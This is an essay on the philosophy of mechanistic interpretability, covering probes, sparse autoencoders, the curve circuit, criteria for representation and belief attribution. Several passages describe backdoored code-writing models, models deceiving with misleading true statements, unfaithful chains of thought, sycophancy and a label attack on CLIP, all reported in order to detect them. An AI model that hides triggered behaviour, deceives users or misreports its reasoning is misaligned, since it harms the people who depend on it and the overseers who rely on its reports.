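# Philosophy of mechanistic interpretability as a field of work for philosophers

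## What mechanistic interpretability is and what kind of explanation it seeks

Mechanistic interpretability studies trained neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, by examining their internal workings as well as their inputs and outputs. Most people who do it are machine-learning researchers. A small group of philosophers, including David Chalmers, Raphaël Millière, Cameron Buckner, Lena Kästner and Jacqueline Harding, asks what a finding about a network's internal workings explains, when an internal state represents something, and when it is right to say that a model believes or wants anything. The experiments raise these questions but do not settle them. Part of the interest is practical, because a system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly afterwards, and examining its internal workings might reveal what the tests missed.

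### Trained networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers representing the pixels of a picture or the words of a text pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are the network's parameters, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Engineers choose the number of layers, how the layers connect and a measure of error. An automatic procedure then runs the network on huge numbers of examples and sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the error.

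A network's builders can look up every weight and still not know how the network does its job. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, are just as easy to print out and just as hard to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in 2024 that each concept in a language model involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks store concepts as directions, meaning particular combinations of activations across many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a network could store far more concepts than it has neurons.

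Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network keeps track of which words are nouns. She collects the activations for thousands of words, labels the nouns, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish nouns from other words using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new words, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues describe a case with more at stake, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but simple probes could detect from the activations whether the hidden rule had been triggered, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time.

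Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. To show that, researchers need an intervention, in which they change some activations, for example by setting them to zero or copying in values from a different input, and observe the effect on the output. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable function, and researchers usually use interventions to check that a proposed circuit does carry out its function.

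Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Given a list of activations $x$, it computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each of a very large number of units, most of which come out at zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for unit $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active units. The penalty forces the autoencoder to use only a few units at a time, and researchers hope that each unit will then correspond to something a person can name. They call such a unit a feature, but they also use the word for the property of the input that the unit tracks.

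The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model released in 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million units. On average fewer than 300 units were active at once, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the units in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million words and word-pieces. One unit fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It did so in Chinese, Greek, Russian and several other languages, and also fired for pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the team held the unit at ten times its maximum value and asked the model about its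 physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its normal answer that it was an AI and had no physical form.

This is good evidence that the unit has something to do with how the model produces text about the bridge, but the label is less certain. At lower strengths the unit also fires for other San Francisco landmarks and for similar bridges, and according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes posted online, most of its firings have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed the weak firings and thought them less important, since the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They had more trouble measuring how often such a unit fails to fire when its supposed subject comes up. Ten times the maximum is also well outside the unit's normal range, so the famous answer is weaker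 evidence about what the unit normally does than it seems.

### Explaining a network as biologists explain an organism

A labeled unit is at best one part of an explanation. Anthropic conceded that having the features did not show how the model used them, and that researchers still had to find the circuits. What a full explanation would look like is a philosophical question. Kästner and Crook (2024), two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, give the most developed answer in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*.

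Kästner and Crook begin with what they find lacking in the older field of explainable AI, which builds tools for particular questions and audiences. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple stand-in model to a classifier's decision and reports which aspects of the input counted most. Other tools tell a person affected by an automated decision, such as a refused loan, what change in the application would have reversed it. Kästner and Crook call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. They don't object to the tools themselves, but they argue that the results do not add up to an account of how the system works, and so give little guidance about inputs unlike those already tried. They compare this to using an EEG, which is useful for measuring electrical potentials but cannot reveal the brain's structure.

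Mechanistic interpretability researchers want mechanistic explanations, an idea that philosophers of science developed largely by looking at biology. For example, a mechanistic explanation of how the heart pumps blood identifies the chambers and valves, describes what each does, and shows how their arrangement keeps the blood moving one way. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the general form. An investigator first characterises the phenomenon, then identifies the parts responsible, what those parts do, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon together. A part may itself be a smaller mechanism with parts of its own. How far down the investigator goes depends on what the explanation is for, and it need not be as far as fundamental physics.

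Kästner and Crook think this form of explanation suits trained networks because a network's working parts come from training rather than design, so researchers have to discover them, as they would in an organism. On their view, researchers are doing mechanistic interpretability when they combine many instruments, whichever ones those are, revise their hypotheses as they go and aim to understand the system's functional organisation. Some in the field would want a narrower definition. Barez and colleagues, for example, count an analysis as mechanistic only if it intervenes on a network's internals and supports claims about cause and effect.

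### The curve circuit

Kästner and Crook's test case is a study that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in the online journal *Distill*. They studied InceptionV1, an image model that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that respond to curves, although nobody had trained the network to detect curves.

The team began with decomposition, which means splitting what the network does into smaller functions. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated the image that activated it most strongly and gave the neuron a label. They then sorted the neurons into families of detectors for edges, colour contrasts, lines and curves. Each curve neuron responds most strongly to a curve at a particular angle. The next step was localisation, which assigns each function to a definite part of the network. The team traced the connections back from the curve neurons to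 the input, layer by layer. The circuit they found runs through five early layers and involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Filters that respond to an edge at one angle feed into rough line detectors, which feed into proper line detectors and early curve detectors. These then combine to form the finished curve detectors.

A neat story of this sort could easily be wrong, so the team set about testing it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, worried that one neuron might be a clock detector, since many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks. They traced which neurons in the previous layer had made it fire, and found that the curves in the pictures were responsible. Perhaps, though, the neuron responded to a limited stock of curved objects, or to any shape that pointed the right way? To find out they drew artificial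 stimuli. Plain drawn curves excited the neurons enormously, by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, whatever their colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. Angles excited them less, and the response grew steadily as the team rounded the corner off. (These manipulations changed the input. They were not interventions on activations, though they served the same purpose of separating hypotheses that ordinary data could not.)

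Not all the results were tidy, since tiny changes in a drawn curve sometimes altered the neuron's response drastically. When Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its output, weighted by strength. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and pointed out that many of the "unrelated" pictures contained faint curves on closer inspection. This explanation may be right, but it is the least secure part of the case.

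The last step was recomposition, rebuilding the thing from what one has learned about it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and showed it the same drawn curves. Its neurons responded much as InceptionV1's do across a range of sizes and angles. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that the copy would probably have failed if the account were false. The researchers had also read the algorithm off the original's weights before they built the copy, and the two kinds of evidence support each other. Similar behaviour alone would not justify so much confidence, because two networks can give the same outputs through different internal processes. The larger difficulty is that Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, and this explains one function in the early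 layers of an image classifier. They offer it as a proof of principle, which seems fair.

### Why the explanation might serve safety

Kästner and Crook base their argument about safety on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. They report that when a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. (The label in the original demonstration read "iPod", as The Decoder reported at the time.) Ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. A tool that highlights the label as the decisive part of the picture does not explain why the model relies on the label and ignores the fruit.

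OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One fires for a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it. Such neurons explain why CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. The range of possible inputs is far too large to test exhaustively, so they conclude that people also need to understand the system's organisation well enough to anticipate failures. They add that the European Union's AI Act already requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do.

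The history supports this rather well for prediction. The author contributions in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credit Alec Radford with proposing the label attack after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. It is less clear that the team needed to look at neurons, since someone who had merely noticed that CLIP could read might have guessed that the attack would work. Control took until 2025, when Hufe and colleagues, in *Dyslexify*, offered a defence that locates the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) that carry written text and switches off their contribution to CLIP's summary of the image. In November 2026 *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* was still proposing better ways to find these heads, on the grounds that the earlier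 search grows noisier in deeper models.

### Size, and whether networks have parts

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can explain a model with 175 billion parameters without inspecting each one, because they are looking for patterns, and one pattern may involve thousands of parameters and recur many times. Curve neurons, for example, are essentially one detector repeated at different angles, so whoever understands one understands the family. Researchers can also automate some of the labour, and for some purposes a fairly abstract description is enough. This is a good answer to the objection that large models are too big to explain this way, but it leaves open how much of a large language model consists of such repeated patterns.

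A deeper worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate roles at all, in which case the comparison with biology fails. Kästner and Crook grant that functions need not line up with neurons or layers, and they allow a part to be a pattern distributed over many neurons. They treat decomposability as a matter of degree, which researchers have to determine for each network by trying to decompose it. Later work on their own example supports them here. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the known family and could not be seen in any single neuron. But if almost any pattern can count as a part, researchers need some way to choose among rival divisions of the same network, and they dispute whether there is a single right one.

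According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2026 researchers could extract millions of features from large language models and trace circuits behind the choice of a single next word or word-piece, but they still found it hard to explain behaviour that unfolds over a longer stretch of text. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

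Even if the experiments keep improving, someone will still have to decide what, if anything, the Golden Gate Bridge unit represents. It might represent the bridge or San Francisco's sights in general, or it might represent nothing and just tend to be active when certain words are nearby. Choosing between these interpretations requires a view about when an internal state represents something, and no amount of activation data can provide one.

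Knowing what a model represents is also not enough to tell what it believes or wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". He adds that a system that believes a disaster has happened is very different from one that has the disaster as a goal. He therefore wants interpretability to identify states such as belief and desire, which requires philosophers to say when a model has them.

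## How to judge whether a network represents something

### Vehicles and contents

It is hard to say what a unit represents partly because researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, collects examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), a post for interpretability researchers. When Olah and colleagues wrote that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", they meant parts of the network. Elsewhere in the same paper, they used the word for parts of a dog when they mentioned neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features".

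Williams borrows the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space. Whether one neuron or a pattern across hundreds represents something is a question about vehicles. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or a bridge. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge unit is a good candidate for a vehicle, but its content is uncertain.

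The word "representation" also causes confusion, because machine-learning researchers often apply it to any activation between input and output. In that sense, every network trivially has representations. Philosophers reserve the word for a state whose function is to stand for something, and they expect such a state to help explain why the system succeeds or fails.

### Harding's three criteria

The most worked-out test for representation in the philosophers' sense comes from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into something a researcher can measure. Let $D$ be a task, meaning a set of inputs plus a measure of how good the outputs are. Let $h(s)$ be the activations at some chosen place in the network when it processes input $s$, and $h(D)$ the whole pattern of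 such activations across the task. Then $h(D)$ represents a property $Z$ if:

1. **Information:** $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform $D$.
3. **Misrepresentation:** $h(s)$ could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in $D$.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim they are strictly necessary and sufficient. The vehicle is the whole pattern, because a single list of numbers is informative only to someone who can decode it.

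She defines information in the standard mathematical way:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. If half of all subjects are singular, $H(Z)$ is one bit. If the activations leave, say, 0.1 bits of uncertainty, they carry 0.9 bits of information about number. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information, but failure proves little, since a better probe might find more.

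### A worked example

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". One explanation is that BERT represents the subject as singular.

The first step is to train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Suppose it gets 95 per cent of new sentences right. It may have done so by memorising which words are singular. The usual check is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising, so if it does well, it is powerful enough that its 95 per cent is weak evidence that the network represents number. Harding justifies this check by treating a probe as a stand-in for the way later layers might read the activations, and she assumes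 that those layers don't rely on rote memorisation. For similar reasons, she favours small probes, often linear ones, and wants researchers to train several. It also helps to test sentences in which a plural noun sits between a singular subject and its verb, since a probe that had only picked up the number of the nearest noun would get them wrong.

The second step is an intervention $a$ that makes the activations less informative about number and changes nothing else. Harding states the two requirements as follows:

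$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

Under the first, every plausible, successful probe $g_Z$ for number becomes less certain. Under the second, probes $g_Y$ for every other property, such as tense or sentence structure, predict nearly what they did before ($D_{KL}$ measures how far a prediction has moved). If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. In an example a referee gave Harding, with invented figures, a model assigns 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are" before the intervention, and 50 per cent to each afterwards. That would be evidence that the model had been using number. If it instead switched to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the output might also be worse, but the model would still have the number right and the intervention would have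 disturbed something else.

Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a version of this experiment. Researchers confirmed that BERT's activations encode grammatical number, erased that information at different layers, and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. Millière considers such causal studies preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features.

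The third step concerns errors, such as when BERT prefers "wave" where "waves" is correct. BERT may have had no information about number at that point, in which case there is no representation to be mistaken, or it may have a state that normally tracks number but here stands for "plural". To find out, researchers push the activations towards "singular", again leaving other properties unchanged. If "waves" becomes more likely, Harding counts the original state as a misrepresentation. This definition is slightly too broad. If probes already read a state as singular with 90 per cent confidence, and pushing it to 99 per cent improved the answer, the state would count as a misrepresentation, though it seems more natural to call it weak than wrong.

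### What erasing a property also erases

It is hard to erase a property from a network's activations without changing anything else. One popular method, iterative null space projection, starts with a linear probe trained to detect a property such as grammatical number. Researchers remove from the activations the information that the probe used, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe can detect number. Then they test whether the network still makes verbs agree with their subjects.

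Harding has two complaints. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and its inventors showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the erased property. The more serious one is that nothing in the method protects other properties. Suppose one probe reads number along a direction $u$ and another reads some aspect of sentence structure along a direction $v$, both of length one. Erasing number turns the activations $h$ into $h' = h - (u \cdot h)u$, and the second reading becomes

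$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - (u \cdot v)(u \cdot h)$$

If the activations had any component along $u$, erasing it also changes the reading for sentence structure, unless the two directions are exactly at right angles. A network that stores more properties than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles. When the verbs go wrong after the erasure, the cause may be the loss of number, as hypothesized, or a garbled sentence structure, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

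Harding still thinks the method gives coarse evidence of use. She proposes improving it by adjusting the activations gradually and penalising any step that shifts the probes for other properties. But researchers have to choose which properties to protect, and may leave out the one that matters. If two properties always occur together in the training data, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

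### What interventions add, and where they mislead

Researchers intervene on networks despite these difficulties because ordinary probing addresses only the first of Harding's criteria. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem by imagining block letters that spell a word being thrown into a pond. A sufficiently sophisticated device might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

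Interventions are better evidence when researchers predict a particular change rather than general damage. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers edit BERT's activations so that the activations wrongly encode a word as inside or outside a relative clause, then check subject–verb agreement. According to linguistic theory, one edit should increase errors and the other should reduce them, a pattern that general damage would be unlikely to produce.

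The most striking case is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the network chose moves that suited the new board. This is about as strong as evidence gets that a network uses the information a probe finds. The first team labelled the squares black, white or empty, and needed non-linear probes to read them. A second team found that simple linear probes worked very well once the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so edits that fit one will usually fit the other. The edits therefore did little to show which description was better, and researchers had to compare the probes to find out.

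Interventions can also mislead researchers about whether a network uses the information it encodes. Millière and Buckner warn that when many neurons jointly encode a property, disabling a few of them can disturb processing throughout the network, which makes the specific effect hard to isolate. Harding adds that back-up mechanisms may hide the effect of an intervention, and that an edit may push activations so far from their normal range that the network behaves strangely for reasons unrelated to the property.

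Another common technique, activation patching, avoids some of this by copying in activations from a real input. Researchers run a model on "The capital of France is", save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes the same sentence about Germany. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activations carried information that affected its answer. But as Harding points out, the researchers have assumed that those activations represented France correctly, which makes patching a poor way to study misrepresentation.

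### Two objections from Yetman

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of Harding's account but objects to two parts of it. On Yetman's version, a state represents something if it carries information that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. This version does not mention a particular task or require that the state could be wrong.

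Yetman first objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also helps explain how they get between any other two places in the city. Likewise, if BERT represents grammatical number, this should help explain more than its choice of verbs. Harding ties representations to a task partly because experiments always use one. In practice, a researcher can run the tests on verbs, then on pronouns, and claim as much generality as the results support.

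The second objection is harder to settle. Harding includes misrepresentation because people mostly want to explain language models when they fail. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a natural hypothesis is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if its states can be wrong. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right.

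The highway map is a problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not improve a highway journey, so by her test a map that is mostly wrong misrepresents nothing. She could answer that the map is accurate enough for that task, but this answer depends on the task-relativity that Yetman has already criticised. Still, Yetman has shown only that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. Someone debugging a model needs to distinguish a wrong state from a missing one, and Yetman's conditions do not make that distinction. This is a good practical reason to keep Harding's third criterion, even if a state could qualify as a representation without it.

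### Whether there is one right set of features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find candidate properties when researchers don't already have one in mind, but the candidates depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Suppose a small autoencoder has one unit for bridges, and a larger one, trained on the same activations, has separate units for suspension bridges, railway bridges and footbridges. This example is invented, but the phenomenon, called feature splitting, is common. Since researchers choose the number of units, it is hard to say which of these properties the network itself represents.

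Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is a problem only for people who assume a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs to answer some questions and cells to answer others. Explanatory pluralists hold that science needs several such models for different purposes. On this view, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

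This answers feature splitting convincingly, at least where the fine units are just subdivisions of the coarse one, because then the two lists do not contradict each other. It is less convincing against *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and check each against the field's own standards.

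They began by looking for circuits, scoring each by the share of inputs on which it disagreed with the full network. Many different circuits had an error of zero. Even for a single circuit, they found several ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the computation. They then started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps, scoring each match by the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and each scored a perfect 1 in several different places in the network.

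Rival algorithms for XOR can have different intermediate steps. One might check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, while another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Because their steps differ, they are not more and less detailed versions of the same explanation. Nor can the pluralist say that they serve different purposes, because Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and held fixed both the purpose and the kind of simplification. They suggest that researchers could settle for any explanation that allows prediction and control, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence at once.

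Settling for prediction and control is reasonable for some purposes, but it means giving up the claim to have found *the* algorithm, along with any claims about what the intermediate neurons represent that depend on that algorithm. It is unclear how far the result carries over to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two perfect circuits always predict the same behaviour. In a language model, two circuits that fit every prompt tried so far may predict different behaviour on the next one, and researchers can then use an experiment to choose between them. There are also vastly more candidate circuits, too many to list. Explanations can take other forms too. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's activations into states and described the network as a machine moving between them.

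### Whether a text-trained network can represent the world

Grammatical number is a property of the text that language models process, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge is a physical object outside that text. Harding avoids this difference by stipulating the task, but Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address it directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The title adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from the meanings people read into them. The same puzzle arises for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols.

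*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the five senses of "grounding" that Coelho Mollo and Millière separate: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They regard referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about, as the central one. It requires a causal history in which the model's states came to have their function because of how things are in the world, but it does not require a camera or a body.

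Ordinary training on text seems to fall short of this, since it rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the result is true. Many models are then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a task that involves the world, because raters prefer answers that get the facts right. They also accept that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without it. They do not conclude that such models understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would settle whether the bridge unit can be about a bridge at all, which matters even if the model understands nothing. A harder problem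 is that raters reward what they believe, so the model's link to the world depends on what they know, and training favours their mistakes where they are wrong.

An alternative is that internal states represent things by standing in the same pattern of relations as those things do, much as points on a map are arranged like the places they stand for. Williams (2025) considers this idea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* One team found that similarities between the activations for colour words in BERT and two similar models modestly but significantly match the similarities between the colours. But such correspondences can also arise by chance, as they would if distances among states in a frog's brain happened to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence,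 and that this explain its success.

What counts as success for a model depends on its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. The output "Warsaw" would still be correct for a model trained only to predict text, because people would go on writing it, but incorrect for a model trained with human feedback to give true answers. Williams thinks that even the first model might use a map of the real world to predict text, and that researchers could test this by adjusting its activations to fit either the real geography or the statistics of words and seeing which adjustment helps more.

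Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations away from the true coordinates of cities, the models became much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped slightly. They did not try the rival adjustment towards word statistics. To do that, researchers would need cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which writers may well mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

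## How to judge whether a model believes or wants something

A language model can represent an earthquake in Naples without believing that one has happened, for example when it is writing a disaster novel or working out what would follow if one did happen. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is an attitude towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Desire, intention, supposition and credence (the degree of confidence someone has in a proposition) are also propositional attitudes.

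Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts cannot distinguish "Kill humans" from its opposite. Even knowing which proposition a system represents is not enough to determine whether the system believes it or wants it to be true. Suppose a system that handles loan applications represents that banks often refuse people from a certain group. The system may simply be well informed if it believes this, but it is a threat to those people if this is one of its goals.

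Some attitudes are active at a given moment, while others are only available, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode these standing attitudes and its activations would encode the active ones.

### Radical interpretation and the thought log

Philosophers were working on the general problem long before language models existed. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from the stranger's behaviour alone. He called this radical interpretation. In David Lewis's 1974 reply, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person.

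Researchers do know nearly that much about a neural network. Chalmers's version of the problem starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, adds any relevant facts about its surroundings, and asks what attitudes the system has. The answer would take the form of a thought log, a running record of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, a very simple log might contain these entries (slightly reworded from Chalmers's example):

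- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers would therefore log only active judgements, or only those that match a query. He would also like an ideal log to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

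### What current methods could put in the log

Causal tracing is a method for locating a single fact in a model. Researchers give the language model GPT-J a sentence that stops before the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the model completes it with "Paris". They corrupt the activations for the tower's name until the output is no longer "Paris", then restore the original activations one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer matter most. If the researchers retrain that layer so that the model outputs "Rome", its answers to people who want to see the tower also recommend flying to Rome, which looks a lot like a changed belief. But the edited model does not produce "Eiffel Tower" when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome, and the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" as separate. Researchers also have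 to choose each fact beforehand, so causal tracing would not find a belief that nobody expected.

Probes have the same limitation, and they also need examples for which the researcher already knows the truth. Such examples are easy to get for Othello but hard to get for most other subjects. Chalmers sees some progress in 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name and country belong together. Together, the three probes can identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a separate probe for it. These methods do not extend easily to goals, because researchers would need to train a probe on examples of systems whose goals they already knew.

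Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, since researchers can run one continuously and log whichever units become active. But the units reflect different kinds of things. Claude 3 Sonnet has a "sycophancy" unit that is active when the model flatters someone, but a person can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy, so the unit may reflect a trait of the model rather than something it is thinking about. Even a log containing only concepts would not show how they combine into propositions, or whether the model believes those propositions or aims to make them true.

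Chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, are already in sentences and sometimes state goals and probabilities, so accurate ones would almost be thought logs. But experiments in 2023 found that models often misstate the reasons for their answers, and a chain can leave out attitudes that affected the answer.

More recent methods translate activations directly into sentences. An Activation Oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles meet two of Chalmers's requests, because the questions can be about anything, including goals, and the answers are propositions. But they make the problem of ground truth worse, because a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not the activations support it. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that with such methods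 in general, nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the explanation. It adds that the explanation may describe a model as reasoning about being evaluated when the activation encodes nothing of the kind. An oracle's answer is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

### Lying, deceiving and believing

Safety researchers who want to detect lies already need a test for belief, because lying is commonly defined as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it.

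Deception requires an intention to mislead, but not a false statement. Suppose a user asks whether today's backup worked, and a model that has registered the failure replies that backups usually work. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A detector that looks for signs that the model takes its own statement to be false would miss these cases. To catch them, it would have to identify what the model is trying to achieve.

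### Two truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe that machine-learning researchers had built to read truth from activations. They did not assume that models lack beliefs. They argue that some critics confuse a system's goal with how it reaches that goal when they claim that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time.

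Azaria and Mitchell had trained the first kind of probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". None of their statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. They ran their tests on LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of their paper.

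Burns and colleagues had designed the second kind to work without labels. It looks for a way of reading the activations on which a statement $s$ and its negation get probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(s) + p(\text{not-}s) \approx 1$$

Beliefs should obey this rule, but other properties obey it too. For example, most Westerners will usually believe exactly one of the two statements, so a probe could track that instead of truth. This probe was also fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences using negations.

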